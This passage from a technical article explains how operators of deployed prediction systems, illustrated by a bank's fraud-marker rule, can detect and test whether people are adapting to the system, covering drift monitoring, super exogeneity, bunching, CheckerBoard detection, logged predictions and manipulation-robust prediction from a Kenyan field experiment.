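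A better solution is to count only the frauds that customers reported within seven days, so that every week is compared at the same age. About 80% of these should carry the marker if nothing has changed. This leaves 50 frauds a week instead of 100, which raises the standard deviation of that share from 4 to 5.7 percentage points, so the alarm will usually take a little longer than with complete and immediate data. The comparison also works only if victims of marked fraud don't start reporting faster or slower relative to victims of unmarked fraud.

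Features are available immediately, so many companies monitor them instead of outcomes. But Leest and colleagues note that changes in features correlate only weakly with losses in a model's accuracy. For the bank, a rise in payments without the marker might mean that fraudsters have adapted, or that more honest customers are using an app that doesn't add it.

Some outcomes are never observed because the AI system prevents them. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a lender whose later data include only the loans it approved. The bank has the same problem if it doesn't investigate the payments it blocks. Customers then report only unmarked frauds, so the marked share of reported fraud is zero both before and after fraudsters adapt. Reported frauds do rise from 20 to 80 a week, but new criminals who never used the marker could cause the same increase.

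The bank can recover some of the missing outcomes by letting a random sample of marked payments through. If it exempts 5%, about 4 marked frauds a week go through at first. Multiplying that number by 20 gives an estimate of all marked frauds, but with a standard deviation of about 39 instead of 4. Judging by JMP's figures, a test with the same settings, rescaled to the larger standard deviation, would take about six weeks to detect a fall from 80 marked frauds a week to 20, compared with one week with complete data. Exempting 25% would reduce the standard deviation to 16 and the delay to about two weeks, but 20 frauds a week would succeed until fraudsters adapt.

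### Changes that are slow, repeated or still to come

A test that keeps updating its baseline can miss a slow change. Suppose the marked share falls by half a point every week. Ignoring random variation, the cumulative-sum test with a fixed baseline of 80 raises an alarm in week 13, when the count is 73.5. But if the bank compares each week with the average of the previous four, the shortfall is always 1.25, which is less than the allowance of 2, so the sum stays at zero even if the share eventually falls to 20. The bank should keep at least one test with a baseline from before the launch, and investigate separately whether seasonal or other outside changes have made that baseline out of date.

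Fraudsters who switch back and forth can make the alarm come too late. Suppose they alternate between four weeks at 80 and four weeks at 72. In each low period the sum rises by 6 a week, reaches 24 in the fourth week and sets off the alarm just before the fraudsters switch back. If the bank responds the following week, the behaviour has already stopped. *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2018) found that a learning agent's detection became less accurate when its opponent switched more often. A library of stored responses helps only if the system can recognize an old strategy before the opponent drops it again.

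A test that looks for one break at a time can also miss a temporary change. Suppose the marked share is 80% for 40 weeks, lower for 20 weeks, and 80% again for 40 weeks. The best single break accounts for only a sixth of the variation that the change adds, while two breaks account for all of it. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (2018) therefore recommends first testing no breaks against any number of breaks up to a maximum, and warns against applying the one-at-a-time procedure mechanically.

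No test can detect a change that has not yet affected the data. Lyu and Xu (2026), in *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent*, compare two opponents against whom a strategy wins with the same probability for n games. After that, only one of them changes, so that the strategy wins less often against it. The first n results follow the same distribution in both cases, so no test on them can tell the opponents apart, however large n is. Similarly, six weeks of fraud data can't show whether fraudsters will drop the marker in week seven. Data from week seven would answer that question, but waiting for it would give the fraudsters another week in which to change.

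## Testing whether the AI system caused the change

The bank can tell from an alarm that fewer frauds carry the marker, but not whether fraudsters reacted to the block or an app update removed the marker. The bank should respond differently in each case, because if fraudsters are reacting, they will probably react to the next detection rule too, whereas the bank can adjust for an app update once.

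Researchers call drift *performative* when the deployed model's own predictions or decisions cause it. Fybish and Susnjak give hospital examples of drift with and without this cause. An ageing population changes the mix of patients whatever software the hospital uses. A system that decides how urgently to treat people may itself also change which patients arrive.

The data sometimes contain clues about the cause. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) simulates drift from several different causes and finds that they leave different patterns. For instance, a change in how the outcome arises can lower a model's accuracy while the features look the same. But the same feature changes in the same way whether fraudsters or an app strips the marker. To tell these two causes apart, the bank needs evidence that would differ depending on whether its own rule caused the change.

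### Breaks in policy and breaks in behavior

Economists developed a test for this problem to find out whether Lucas's argument applied to real policies. It asks whether a model of people's behavior breaks when the process that sets policy breaks. If the model survives such changes, the policy variable is *super exogenous* for it. Hendry and Santos (2008), in *An Automatic Test of Super Exogeneity*, give three conditions from a 1993 paper by Robert Engle and David Hendry:

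1. The coefficient that links behavior to the policy variable is constant over time.
2. That coefficient describes how people respond to policy, and isn't a by-product of how they form expectations.
3. The model's coefficients don't change when policymakers change how they set policy.

Suppose the bank blocks a share z of marked payments, and z varies randomly from week to week around an average m. As in the coin-toss example, fraudsters know the average but not this week's figure, so the marked share is 0.8 − 0.6m. While m stays at 0.2, the marked share is 68% whatever the value of z, so a regression of the marked share on z has a slope of zero. The bank might conclude that fraudsters ignore the block. If it then raises m to 0.7, the marked share falls to 38%, and the regression stops predicting it correctly in the same week that the policy changes.

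Let β be the effect of expected policy on behavior and γ the slope from regressing behavior on actual policy. When average policy shifts by λ, the regression line shifts by (β − γ)λ. Here the shift is (−0.6 − 0) × 0.5, or −30 percentage points.

If fraudsters could see z each week and responded to it directly, the marked share would be 0.8 − 0.6z both before and after the change. The model would pass the test even though fraudsters were reacting to the block. Passing therefore means that the old equation still predicts the effect of the new rule, not that the AI system changed nobody's behavior.

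Hendry and Engle's conditions would be hard to check by eye, so Hendry and Santos automate the test in two steps:

1. Predict the policy variable from past data, and add a separate indicator for every period, which equals one in that period and zero otherwise. A regression can't estimate more coefficients than it has observations, so enter half of the indicators at a time. Keep those that are statistically significant, because they mark the periods when policy departed from its usual pattern.
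2. Add the indicators that remain to the model of behavior and test whether they jointly improve it. If they do, the model of behavior broke when policy did.

The test can make the policy seem responsible for a change that something else caused at the same time. For example, if a wave of fraud by a new gang led the bank to tighten its rule, the marked share might shift in the same week even if no fraudster knew about the rule.

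A break test also detects some changes far better than others. In one simulation, Hendry and Santos changed every coefficient in a two-variable system but left the long-run averages unchanged. A standard break test with a 1% significance level detected the change in fewer than 15% of runs. When they changed only the intercepts, by five standard deviations of the random errors, the averages moved and the test detected the change almost every time, even if it lasted only one period. Similarly, if fraudsters moved the marker from large payments to small ones but kept it on 80% of frauds, the change would be hard to detect with a test on the weekly share.

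A larger policy change also makes the failure easier to detect. Hendry and Santos simulated 100 periods in which average policy shifted for the last 20, with a true response β of 0.75 and a regression slope γ of 2. Their test detected the failure in 11% of runs when policy shifted by two standard deviations, 76% when it shifted by three and nearly 100% when it shifted by four. With 300 periods, 50 of them after the shift, it detected the failure in 72% of runs when policy shifted by two standard deviations.

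An AI system's operator has an advantage over these economists because it knows when it changed its rule. When Hendry and Santos supplied the correct dates, the test detected the two-standard-deviation failure in 100% of runs with only 100 periods. A bank that records its software versions can skip the first step and test for a break in fraudsters' behavior at the dates of its updates.

A later version of the method uses indicators that switch on at some date and stay on, which suits lasting changes better. Castle, Hendry and Martinez (2017) propose it in *Evaluating Forecasts, Narratives and Policy using a Test of Invariance* as a way for a government to check, before changing a policy, whether its model is likely to still hold afterward.

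### Whether Lucas's argument shows up in data

For decades, economists looking for the breaks that Lucas predicted mostly failed to find them. Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, collected every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited his 1976 paper. They found almost no evidence for his argument and many studies that rejected it for particular economic relationships. *An empirical critique of the Lucas critique* (2000) combined the results of earlier studies and reported that support for Lucas disappeared once it discounted models of doubtful quality. Estrella and Fuhrer, two Federal Reserve economists, compared models that include people's expectations with models based only on past data. Lucas's argument favors the models with expectations, but some of them appeared less stable than the models based on past data when monetary policy changed.

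Britain's demand for money is one of the best-studied cases. Hendry and Santos examined quarterly data from 1964 to 1989 and found ten breaks in the processes behind total spending, inflation and interest rates. Adding those dates to a model of how much money people held made no significant difference. A looser criterion produced 37 breaks, and adding these made a difference that was just significant at the 5% level. They conclude there is minimal evidence that people changed their behavior.

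People may still be looking ahead despite such a result. Hendry and Santos suggest that inflation and interest rates were so hard to predict that people expected the latest figure to continue. Someone who forecasts this way is looking ahead, but won't change their method when policymakers change how they set interest rates. A fraudster who assumes the bank will block as much this week as it did last week would pass the test for the same reason.

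Other economists blame the tests. Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, simulated an economy in which policy changes substantially altered people's behavior, and the super exogeneity test could not detect this in small samples. Decades of passes are therefore weak evidence against Lucas, since many of the studies might have reported a pass even if policy changes had altered behavior.

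Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, give another reason for the missing evidence. The usual tests assume that random variation is equally large before and after a policy change, but the policy itself can alter that variation. Suppose the bank has 80 weeks of data from before a new rule and 20 weeks from after it, and the standard deviation of the marked share was 8 points before and 2 points after. The correct standard error of the difference between the two averages is √(64/80 + 4/20) = 1 point. A test that assumes equal variation uses 1.8 points instead, so it would fail to detect a real fall of 3 points, which is three times the correct standard error.

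Lubik and Surico's main case is the early 1980s, when the US Federal Reserve began to respond much more strongly to inflation and the economy became less volatile. Once they allowed for the change in volatility, they found that Lucas's argument mattered in both simulated and actual US data.

Macroeconomic data were probably usually too weak to settle this dispute. An analyst can avoid repeating the problem by simulating a reaction large enough to affect the decision, adding it to the real data from before the change, and counting how often the test detects it. If the test detects it only one time in ten, a pass is very little evidence that no such reaction occurred.

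### Invariant causal prediction

In a related method, *invariant causal prediction*, analysts look for causes by comparing several settings, such as regions or periods. The statisticians Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen introduced it in 2016. It relies on the idea that if an analyst has included all the direct causes of an outcome, the outcome should depend on them in the same way in every setting.

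Suppose the bank has data from four regions and, for simplicity, that there is no random variation.

| Region | Block in force | App update released | Frauds with the marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | No | No | 80% |
| South | No | Yes | 80% |
| East | Yes | No | 20% |
| West | Yes | Yes | 20% |

The method tests every combination of possible causes. The combination with no causes fails because it would make the marked share the same everywhere, and it isn't. The app update alone also fails, because North and East both lack the update but have different shares. The block alone passes, and so do the block and the update together. The method reports only the causes that appear in every passing combination, which here is just the block.

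With data from North and West alone, either the block or the update could explain the difference. Each passes the test on its own, so no cause appears in every passing combination and the method identifies none. This caution is useful, but the bank then needs settings in which the block and the update didn't arrive together. The bank also has to assume that the regions affect the marked share only through the listed causes. If a different gang that never used the marker operated in both East and West, the method would wrongly identify the block as a cause.

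### Bunching at a cutoff

When people manipulate their figures to meet a cutoff, the distribution of those figures often shows it. Someone who needs a score below 47 has no reason to aim for 30 if 46 will do, so scores pile up just inside the cutoff and leave a gap just outside it.

Colombia's poverty score is a well-known example. Officials scored households from 0 to 100 based on interviews, and those below 47 qualified for many social programs. Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, found a sharp drop in the number of households at exactly that score. The drop emerged only after local officials received the formula in 1997, and it was larger where elections for mayor were more competitive. Camacho and Conover estimated that the corruption cost about 7% of the national health and social security budget.

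The timing and location of the drop make most outside explanations implausible. A recession or a change in the questionnaire could move many households' scores, but neither would be likely to create a break at 47 just as officials learned how to calculate the score. The pattern also suggests that mayors were responsible, since they had more to gain from households qualifying in towns with close elections, while the households themselves did not.

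The bank could look for the same trace if its system sent every payment of $500 or more to be checked by hand. Suppose that before the rule there were 20 frauds a month between $490 and $499 and another 20 between $500 and $509, and that afterwards there were 36 in the lower range and 4 in the upper. If fraudsters were ignoring the cutoff, about half of the 40 should still fall on each side, and chance would produce a split this uneven less than once in a million months. The lower range gained 16 frauds and the upper range lost 16, which suggests that fraudsters reduced 16 payments by a few dollars.

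This test assumes that without the rule, the numbers would change smoothly across the cutoff. Prices often violate that assumption because shops like to charge $499. The bank should compare the pattern with the one from the months before the rule, or from a bank with a different cutoff. Moving the cutoff to $430 would be a more convincing test, because shop prices couldn't explain a pile-up that moved with it.

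A lack of bunching is weaker evidence. Fraudsters can't aim just below a cutoff they don't know, and many AI systems combine hundreds of features into a score that outsiders never see. If people can influence their scores only roughly, the scores will spread over a wide range with no sharp edge. Fraudsters who drop the marker don't create a pile-up either, because a payment either has the marker or doesn't.

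### Changing predictions in a known pattern

Another way to separate the AI system's effect from outside causes is to change its predictions on a schedule and see whether behavior follows. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, turned this idea into a test called CheckerBoard detection. It has three stages:

1. *Assign predictions by pattern.* Divide the range of one feature into bands and give neighboring bands opposite predictions, like the squares on a checkerboard. After a fixed number of cases, called a trial, swap the predictions. The deployed model plays no part in these cases.
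2. *Measure the change within each trial.* Compare the first cases in the trial with the last ones, and calculate how the density of each class has changed. Do this separately for cases that the pattern predicted correctly and for those it predicted incorrectly.
3. *Compare the two sets of changes.* Use a Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether the values in one set tend to be higher than those in the other. If the difference is significant, conclude that the predictions are influencing the data.

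The bank could alternate every two months between blocking marked payments below $500 and blocking those above $500. If the block drives fraudsters away from the marker, marked fraud should fall in the blocked band and recover in the other after each switch. An app update that strips the marker would reduce marked fraud in both bands, and the drop wouldn't reverse with each switch. Fraudsters might keep the marker and move to the other band instead. This would distort an estimate of the block's effect, but it would make the test more likely to detect a reaction to the block, since moving is also a reaction.

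The bank would need at least five trials to reach the 1% significance level, which would take ten months at two months each. With four trials, a two-sided Mann-Whitney test can't give a p-value below 2.9%, even if every change in the blocked band is lower than every change in the other band. Shorter trials wouldn't help if fraudsters need four weeks to notice a change.

Gower-Winter and colleagues tested the method mostly on artificial data. Each run had 100,000 cases, with trials of 1,000 cases, and they compared the first 100 cases of a trial with the last 100. They used a 1% significance level and repeated each experiment 50 times. Cases came from a set of sources, each with a weight that determined how common it was. The starting weights were random numbers between 0 and 1. Each time a source received a particular prediction, its weight rose or fell, and the size of that change is the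 strength of the reaction.

| Strength of the reaction | Detected when predictions make cases rarer | Detected when only one of two classes reacts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| 0.0001 | 4% | 10% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 72% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 96% |

The test reliably finds strong reactions but misses weak ones. Longer trials help because a reaction has more time to build up. Across the experiments, the test raised false alarms in 0% to 20% of the runs that had no reaction. Gower-Winter and colleagues consider this low, but two tests at the 1% level, one for each class, should produce false alarms in only about 2% of runs. A bank that used the method should run it on simulated data without a reaction to measure its true false alarm rate.

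Drift from outside causes seldom made the test give a wrong result. The test worked under sudden changes unless they happened more often than the swaps, and it usually worked under gradual ones. It can still fail if a group of cases happens to drift from one band to another during a trial, because this looks like a reaction to the predictions.

Ordinary drift detectors were worse at identifying the cause. One that monitors features detected all but the weakest reactions when paired with a model that provoked them, and it outperformed CheckerBoard in that setting, but it can't distinguish those reactions from outside drift. Another, which monitors errors, detected nothing in any experiment. The reactions made the model's predictions come true, so the model's errors didn't rise.

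#### The cost of assigning predictions by pattern

A pattern that ignores the evidence will be wrong about many cases, and the test needs many cases to work. In one experiment, the test detected the reaction in 100% of runs when the pattern handled every case, 58% when a live model handled a quarter of them, and 4% when the model handled half. A finer pattern that contradicted the model more often raised the last two figures to 100% and 12%. The live model had already pushed the data into a stable state, leaving no further changes to detect. The method therefore works best at launch, before people have finished adapting. Gower-Winter and colleagues suggest starting with the pattern alone and gradually handing cases over to the model.

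Fraud detection poses a more serious problem. Gower-Winter and colleagues also added simulated reactions to three real datasets. The test detected these reactions nearly perfectly in the loan application and water quality data, except when the reaction was very weak. It failed completely on credit card payments, of which only 0.172% were fraudulent. At that rate, only about one in six windows of 100 payments contains any fraud, so the test has almost nothing to compare.

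Blocking half of all payments would also stop far too many honest ones. Of 100,000 such payments, 172 are fraudulent, so the pattern would stop 86 frauds and about 49,900 honest payments. The bank could reduce the harm by applying the pattern only to marked payments, as in the example above, and by counting frauds instead of payments when it sets the length of a trial. For decisions about medical treatment or mortgages, deliberately giving people wrong predictions would usually be unacceptable even on a small scale.

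Nobody has yet shown how the method performs on real reactions. These experiments used only simulated reactions, and it isn't clear how strong those should be to match the reactions of a real population of fraudsters or borrowers.

Two later papers address related problems. *Performative Drift Resistant Classification Using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks* (2025) describes a classifier designed to keep working when its own predictions shift the data. This is useful once the cause is known, but it doesn't establish the cause. *Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (2025) presents a detector that identifies which features have gained or lost predictive value. The bank could use it to identify the marker as a feature worth investigating, but not to determine whether fraudsters or an app had removed the marker.

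### Learning from logged predictions

An operator that can't experiment may still have useful records. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, ask when past data can reveal the effect of a prediction on the outcome it is about. One of their examples is a lender that charges higher interest to applicants with a high predicted risk of default, which makes them more likely to default. Let X be an applicant's features, Ŷ the prediction and Y the outcome. The lender wants to know

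E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)]

which is the average outcome for people with features x if the lender gave them the prediction ŷ.

If the model always gives the same prediction to people with the same features, the records generally can't show whether the model caused the change. Suppose x is an applicant's level of debt, from 0 to 1, and the model predicts a default rate of 0.4x. The recorded default rate is also 0.4x, so the model looks perfectly accurate. At least three explanations fit these records equally well, but they imply different outcomes under a new model that predicted 0.2x.

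| Explanation | Default rate | At x = 1, old model | At x = 1, new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions have no effect | 0.4x | 40% | 40% |
| Debt and predictions both matter | 0.2x + 0.5ŷ | 40% | 30% |
| Only predictions matter | ŷ | 40% | 20% |

More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because debt and the prediction always move together. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe three situations in which the records can show whether the prediction caused the change.

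If the lender adds random noise to its predictions, some applicants with x = 1 will receive a prediction of 30% and others 50%. The two groups' default rates will be equal if predictions have no effect, 10 percentage points apart under the second explanation and 20 points apart under the third. The lender can draw conclusions only about predictions that these applicants had some chance of receiving. Some systems already add noise to protect privacy, but a lender that assigned interest rates at random would run into trouble with its regulator.

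A lender can estimate the effect of its predictions without randomness if its model is more complex than the direct effect of debt on default. Suppose the model predicts a default rate of 0.3x + 0.1x², where x is debt, and the lender knows that the direct effect of debt is a straight line. Any curve in the actual default rate must then come from the predictions. If the records show a rate of 0.35x + 0.05x², the effect of the prediction is 0.05/0.1 = 0.5. This method fails if debt itself has a curved effect, and it assumes that the effects of debt and the prediction add together.

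**Predictions in categories.** If the model only labels people as high or low risk, applicants just either side of the cutoff are nearly identical but get different labels. A jump in the default rate at the cutoff measures the label's effect if everything else changes smoothly there. Applying the result to people far from the cutoff again requires the two effects to be additive. The comparison can also mislead if applicants manipulate their figures to get the better label, since those who succeed may differ from those who don't. A bunching test is a good check for such manipulation.

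In all three situations, the analyst can train an ordinary machine-learning model to predict the outcome from both the features and the logged prediction. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tried this on US census data with simulated effects. When a small amount of noise, extra complexity or rounding made the effect identifiable, the method predicted outcomes under a new model about as well as if it had trained on data collected under that model. When none of these was present, including the prediction made the results worse. In the learned model, the outcome depended entirely on the prediction, as in the third explanation in the table. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recommend changing a deployed model in small steps, because the conclusions become less reliable the further a new model's predictions are from the old ones.

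None of this is possible if nobody recorded the predictions. With records of only debt and defaults, the lender would expect the default rate at x = 1 to stay at 40% under the new model, but the rate will be 30% if the second explanation is true. The 10-point error is the strength of the effect, 0.5, times the 20-point change in the prediction, and a larger dataset wouldn't reduce it. A lender that has kept the old model and the exact inputs can recalculate its predictions, but it can't recover random noise that it didn't save.

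Hospitals face the same problem when they predict which patients are likely to be readmitted. As Fybish and Susnjak explain, a patient flagged as high-risk may receive extra care that keeps them out of hospital. A new model trained on the results can underestimate the danger to similar patients who don't get that care. To correct this, hospitals need at least a record of who was flagged and how staff responded.

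The method has a large gap when people react strategically, because it assumes that predictions affect outcomes but not people's features, and that one person's prediction doesn't affect anyone else. Those assumptions may hold for a borrower who struggles with a higher interest rate. But a fraudster who removes the marker has changed a feature, so the bank's log of predictions wouldn't be enough to measure the reaction.

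### Matching the test to the evidence

| Test | Data needed | Main assumption | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super exogeneity | A long record of policy and behavior, with at least one clear change in policy | Nothing else changed behavior on the same dates | Misses real reactions in short records |
| Invariant causal prediction | Several regions or periods with different rules | Settings affect the outcome only through the listed causes | Names no cause when possible causes arrive together |
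| Bunching | Individual scores or amounts near a cutoff, ideally from before the rule too | Numbers would change smoothly across the cutoff without the rule | Mistakes round prices for manipulation, or misses it when the cutoff is secret |
| CheckerBoard | Many cases with predictions assigned by pattern | Outside changes don't follow the swaps | Misses weak or slow reactions and rare outcomes |
| Logged predictions | Features, predictions and outcomes for each case | People's features don't react, and one person's prediction doesn't affect others | Credits predictions with the effects of features when the two always move together |

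## Predicting the reaction to a rule not yet tried

The bank can't predict how fraudsters would react to a different rule just from evidence that they reacted to the block. It could try several rules and keep the best, as in Munro's experiments, but each trial exposes customers to a rule that may work badly. Or it could estimate what people gain and give up by reacting, then calculate their response to an untried rule.

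### The response model

Suppose a rule pays a person β for each unit of a feature x, such as the number of calls they make in a week. Without the rule they would choose x₀. Moving away from x₀ costs them (c/2)(x − x₀)², so small changes are cheap and larger ones get steadily more expensive. They choose x to maximize

βx − (c/2)(x − x₀)²

One more unit earns β and costs c(x − x₀). The person stops when these are equal, which gives

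x = x₀ + β/c

With c = 0.5, a person who normally makes 20 calls makes 22 if each call earns one cent and 24 if each earns two. An analyst who has estimated x₀ and c under one reward can therefore predict x under any other. With several features, β and x become lists and c becomes a matrix C, which can represent how changing one feature makes another easier or harder to change. The response is then x₀ + C⁻¹β.

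A yes-or-no feature such as the marker needs a slightly different version. If a payment is worth v to a fraudster and the bank blocks marked payments with probability π, he expects to lose πv by keeping the marker, so he removes it if removal costs less than that. Suppose the cost of removal is spread evenly between 0 and v for 60 of the 80 marked payments and is above v for the other 20. Fraudsters then remove the marker from 60π payments, so the marked share is 0.8 − 0.6π, the straight line assumed in earlier examples.

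Assuming the even spread, one trial with π = 0.2, in which fraudsters removed the marker from 12 payments, would be enough to predict that they would remove it from 60 if blocking were certain. The trial would have had the same result if removal were trivial for those 12 payments and impossible for the rest, but certain blocking would then stop 68 frauds a week instead of 20.

### Training a rule on the behavior it will cause

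Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, build the response model into the estimation of a decision rule. An ordinary regression looks for the α and β that make α + βx₀ as close as possible to the outcome y. Their method minimizes the average of

[y − α − β(x₀ + β/c)]²

which is the squared error after people have reacted to β.

If everyone had the same c, gaming would raise every prediction by β²/c, and lowering α by that amount would cancel the effect. Gaming makes the predictions less accurate because c differs between people. In a simple example, y equals x₀, which has a variance of 1, and 1/c has a variance of 2 and is unrelated to x₀. With the best α, the average squared error is (1 − β)² before anyone reacts and (1 − β)² + 2β⁴ afterwards. Ordinary regression gives β = 1, which has no error in the old data but an error of 2 once people react. The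 robust choice is β = 0.5, with an error of 0.25 in the old data and 0.375 after the reaction.

The robust rule gives up some accuracy on past data in return for more accuracy after launch. It usually does so by putting less weight on features that are easy to change. But if a feature is easiest to change for the people the rule is meant to identify, a large change is informative, and the feature may deserve more weight.

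### A field experiment in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues tested the method on 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Their app recorded more than 1,000 features of how people used their phones, including calls, texts and battery charging. It imitated the apps of digital lenders, which use such data to decide who gets a loan. Fraudsters already exploit those lenders. One used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's algorithm and took $30,000 in a day. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app paid weekly rewards instead.

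Each week in the first stage, the researchers randomly assigned each participant either no incentive or a reward for one behavior, such as three Kenyan shillings (about three US cents) for every text sent in the evening. The size of the reward was also random, and a few participants faced a deduction instead. The researchers estimated each person's x₀ from the weeks without incentives, and c from how behavior changed under the random rewards.

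| Behavior | Estimated c | Predicted change if each unit earns 1 cent |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 more |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 more |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 more |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 more |
| Different people who text them | 6.04 | 0.2 more |
| Average length of evening calls (seconds) | 19,761 | Almost none |

A direct comparison of rewarded and unrewarded weeks found about 25 extra texts for each cent of reward, close to the model's 29, although the estimate is imprecise. People also differed in how easily they could change their behavior. Those at the 90th percentile found it twice as easy as those at the 10th.

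In the second stage, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if its rule predicted that they were, for example, high earners. The researchers randomized whether the rule was robust or an ordinary one fitted by LASSO, a form of regression that keeps only a few features. They also randomized whether the rule was secret or disclosed. Participants in the disclosed group saw the formula and could use a calculator in the app to see how much they would earn by behaving differently.

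The researchers knew each participant's income and other characteristics from earlier data, so they could compare each payment with the one the person should have received. In August, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) released an updated appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* that gives the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) across all the characteristics tested.

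| Measured error | Ordinary rules | Robust rules |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the ordinary rules raised their error by 23%. Among disclosed rules, the robust ones had an 11% lower error (p = 0.021). If an institution replaced a secret ordinary rule with a disclosed robust one, its error would rise by 9%. The average gain from robust rules may be smaller elsewhere, because the researchers favored characteristics for which the two methods produced different rules.

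### Predicting a rule's error before launch

The appendix also uses the response model to predict the errors of rules that the researchers re-estimated after the experiment. The ordinary rule for income pays 0.66 cents for each call made and 0.14 cents for each text received, and deducts 0.50 cents for each text sent. The robust rule pays 0.53 cents for each call made, and deducts 0.10 cents for each text sent and another 0.12 cents for each text sent or received in the evening.

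| Rule for income | Predicted error if secret | Predicted error if disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $3.572 | $3.876 |
| Robust | $3.584 | $3.591 |
| Ordinary, using only the half of features that are hardest to change | $3.602 | $3.602 |
| Robust, using costs guessed in a survey | $3.577 | $3.644 |

The response model explains why gaming harms the ordinary rule more. Changing a feature with weight β by β/c raises a person's payment by β²/c, so halving the weight cuts the gain from gaming to a quarter. With the estimated costs, a typical person could gain about 9 cents under the ordinary rule, mostly by sending fewer texts, and about 1 cent under the robust rule. Lowering the rule's constant term would offset the average gain but not the differences between people, which cause the predicted damage.

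Dropping the easily changed features protects the rule against disclosure but discards useful information. The robust rule keeps some of that information and has a slightly lower predicted error.

The researchers surveyed 171 people, including 13 experts, on how they thought Kenyans would respond to rewards. Their guesses correlated only weakly with the measured costs (0.30), but a robust rule that used them to predict income still avoided most of the predicted damage. The guesses made no real difference to a similar rule that predicted intelligence test scores. A bank that can't run an experiment might still do better with rough estimates of the costs than with none.

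All the figures in this table are predictions. In the experiment, slightly different versions of the two income rules had errors of $3.68 (ordinary) and $3.48 (robust) when disclosed. With fewer than 100 observations for each, chance could easily explain the gap (p = 0.495), so the pooled results are much better evidence for the method than the income rule results are.

The income rules were also weak predictors. Phone data explained only about 3% of the variation in income, so paying everyone the average amount would have raised the error by less than 2%. The model predicts that disclosure raises the ordinary rule's error by 8.5%, which would make the rule less accurate than one that ignored the phone data.

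### Where people depart from the model

The response model assumes a *best response*: people know the rule and choose what is best for them given their costs. The Kenyan data support parts of this assumption. Behavior changed roughly in proportion to the reward, as quadratic costs imply, but people seemed to respond less to deductions than to payments.

When people didn't know the rule, only 38.5% of the estimated changes in their behavior were in the direction it rewarded. When the rule was disclosed, the figure was 75.4%, although few of the individual changes were statistically significant. This fits the finding of Goergen and colleagues that applicants act more analytical when they expect an AI assessor, whatever it rewards. For a secret rule, the β in x₀ + β/c should therefore be the reward that people expect, which an analyst has to measure separately.

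The disclosed condition was also unusually favorable to best response, since few lenders give applicants the exact formula and a calculator. Even so, the model greatly overestimated the error of the ordinary rules when they were disclosed, predicting $7.81 where Björkegren and colleagues measured $4.64. For the robust rules, it predicted $4.03 and the measured error was $4.13. The model is probably more accurate for robust rules because they give people less reason to react, so a mistake about the size of the reaction matters less.

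The model was better at ranking disclosed rules from best to worst than at predicting their exact errors. That makes it useful for choosing between rules, but a bank shouldn't use it to budget for fraud losses. The test of the ranking also wasn't fully independent, because during the experiment the researchers had monitored how well different versions of the model fitted the results.

Another simplification is to assume that changing one behavior doesn't make another easier or harder to change. Participants who were paid for missed incoming calls also sent more texts, perhaps to ask people to ring them. The researchers set such cross-effects to zero because they could not estimate most of them precisely. A fraudster who rewrites a script to remove the marker might find it easy to change the payment amount at the same time, and a model that treated the two changes separately would underestimate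 the reaction.

### Gaming and improvement

The Kenyan experiment treated every reaction as gaming, because it measured participants' characteristics beforehand and making more calls for a week doesn't raise anyone's income. In other settings, a reaction may be an *improvement*, which improves the outcome as well as changing the feature. A borrower who pays off debts to raise a credit score may become less likely to default, while one who raises it by becoming an authorized user on a relative's credit card may be just as likely to default as before.

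Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Causal Strategic Classification*, show that a prediction model is affected differently by reactions that change the outcome and reactions that change only the measured feature. Suppose 20% of borrowers with no savings default, and the rate falls by one percentage point for every $100 saved. A lender rewards savings, so people who had $500 raise their balance to $1,000. If they saved the extra money and saving itself reduces defaults, 10% of them will default, as the old model predicts for anyone with $1,000. The relationship between savings and default stays the same even though the mix of borrowers has changed. If they instead borrowed the extra $500 from a friend for a day, 15% will default, and the model's prediction of 10% will be too low.

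The lender can't tell from its old records which will happen, because savings and defaults are related in the same way in both cases. John Miller, Smitha Milli and Moritz Hardt proved in 2020 that designing rewards that reduce defaults is at least as hard as causal inference, because a lender with a reliable method for finding such rewards could use it to discover which features cause default. A lender that wants improvement must therefore run experiments or make causal assumptions, however many old records it has.

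### Changes of rule as instruments

A lender that has changed its rule several times may be able to use those changes to distinguish gaming from improvement. In statistics, an *instrument* is something that shifts a possible cause but affects the outcome only through that cause. In 2022, Keegan Harris and colleagues showed that published scoring rules can serve as instruments, because a change in the rule gives people a reason to change their features.

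Suppose the lender assigns two published rules at random across its branches. The second puts more weight on savings. Applicants have average savings of $400 under the first rule and $600 under the second, and 12% and 11% of them default. The estimated effect of savings is

(11 − 12) / (600 − 400) = −0.005

or half a percentage point fewer defaults for each extra $100. In the records as a whole, defaults fall by a full point per $100, partly because people with secure jobs both save more and default less. Under pure gaming, the default rate would have been 12% at both sets of branches and the estimated effect would be zero.

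The lender needs at least as many independent changes in the rule as there are features. If it always raised the weights on savings and income together, it could not separate their effects. The method first predicts the features from the published rules, then fits the outcome to those predictions.

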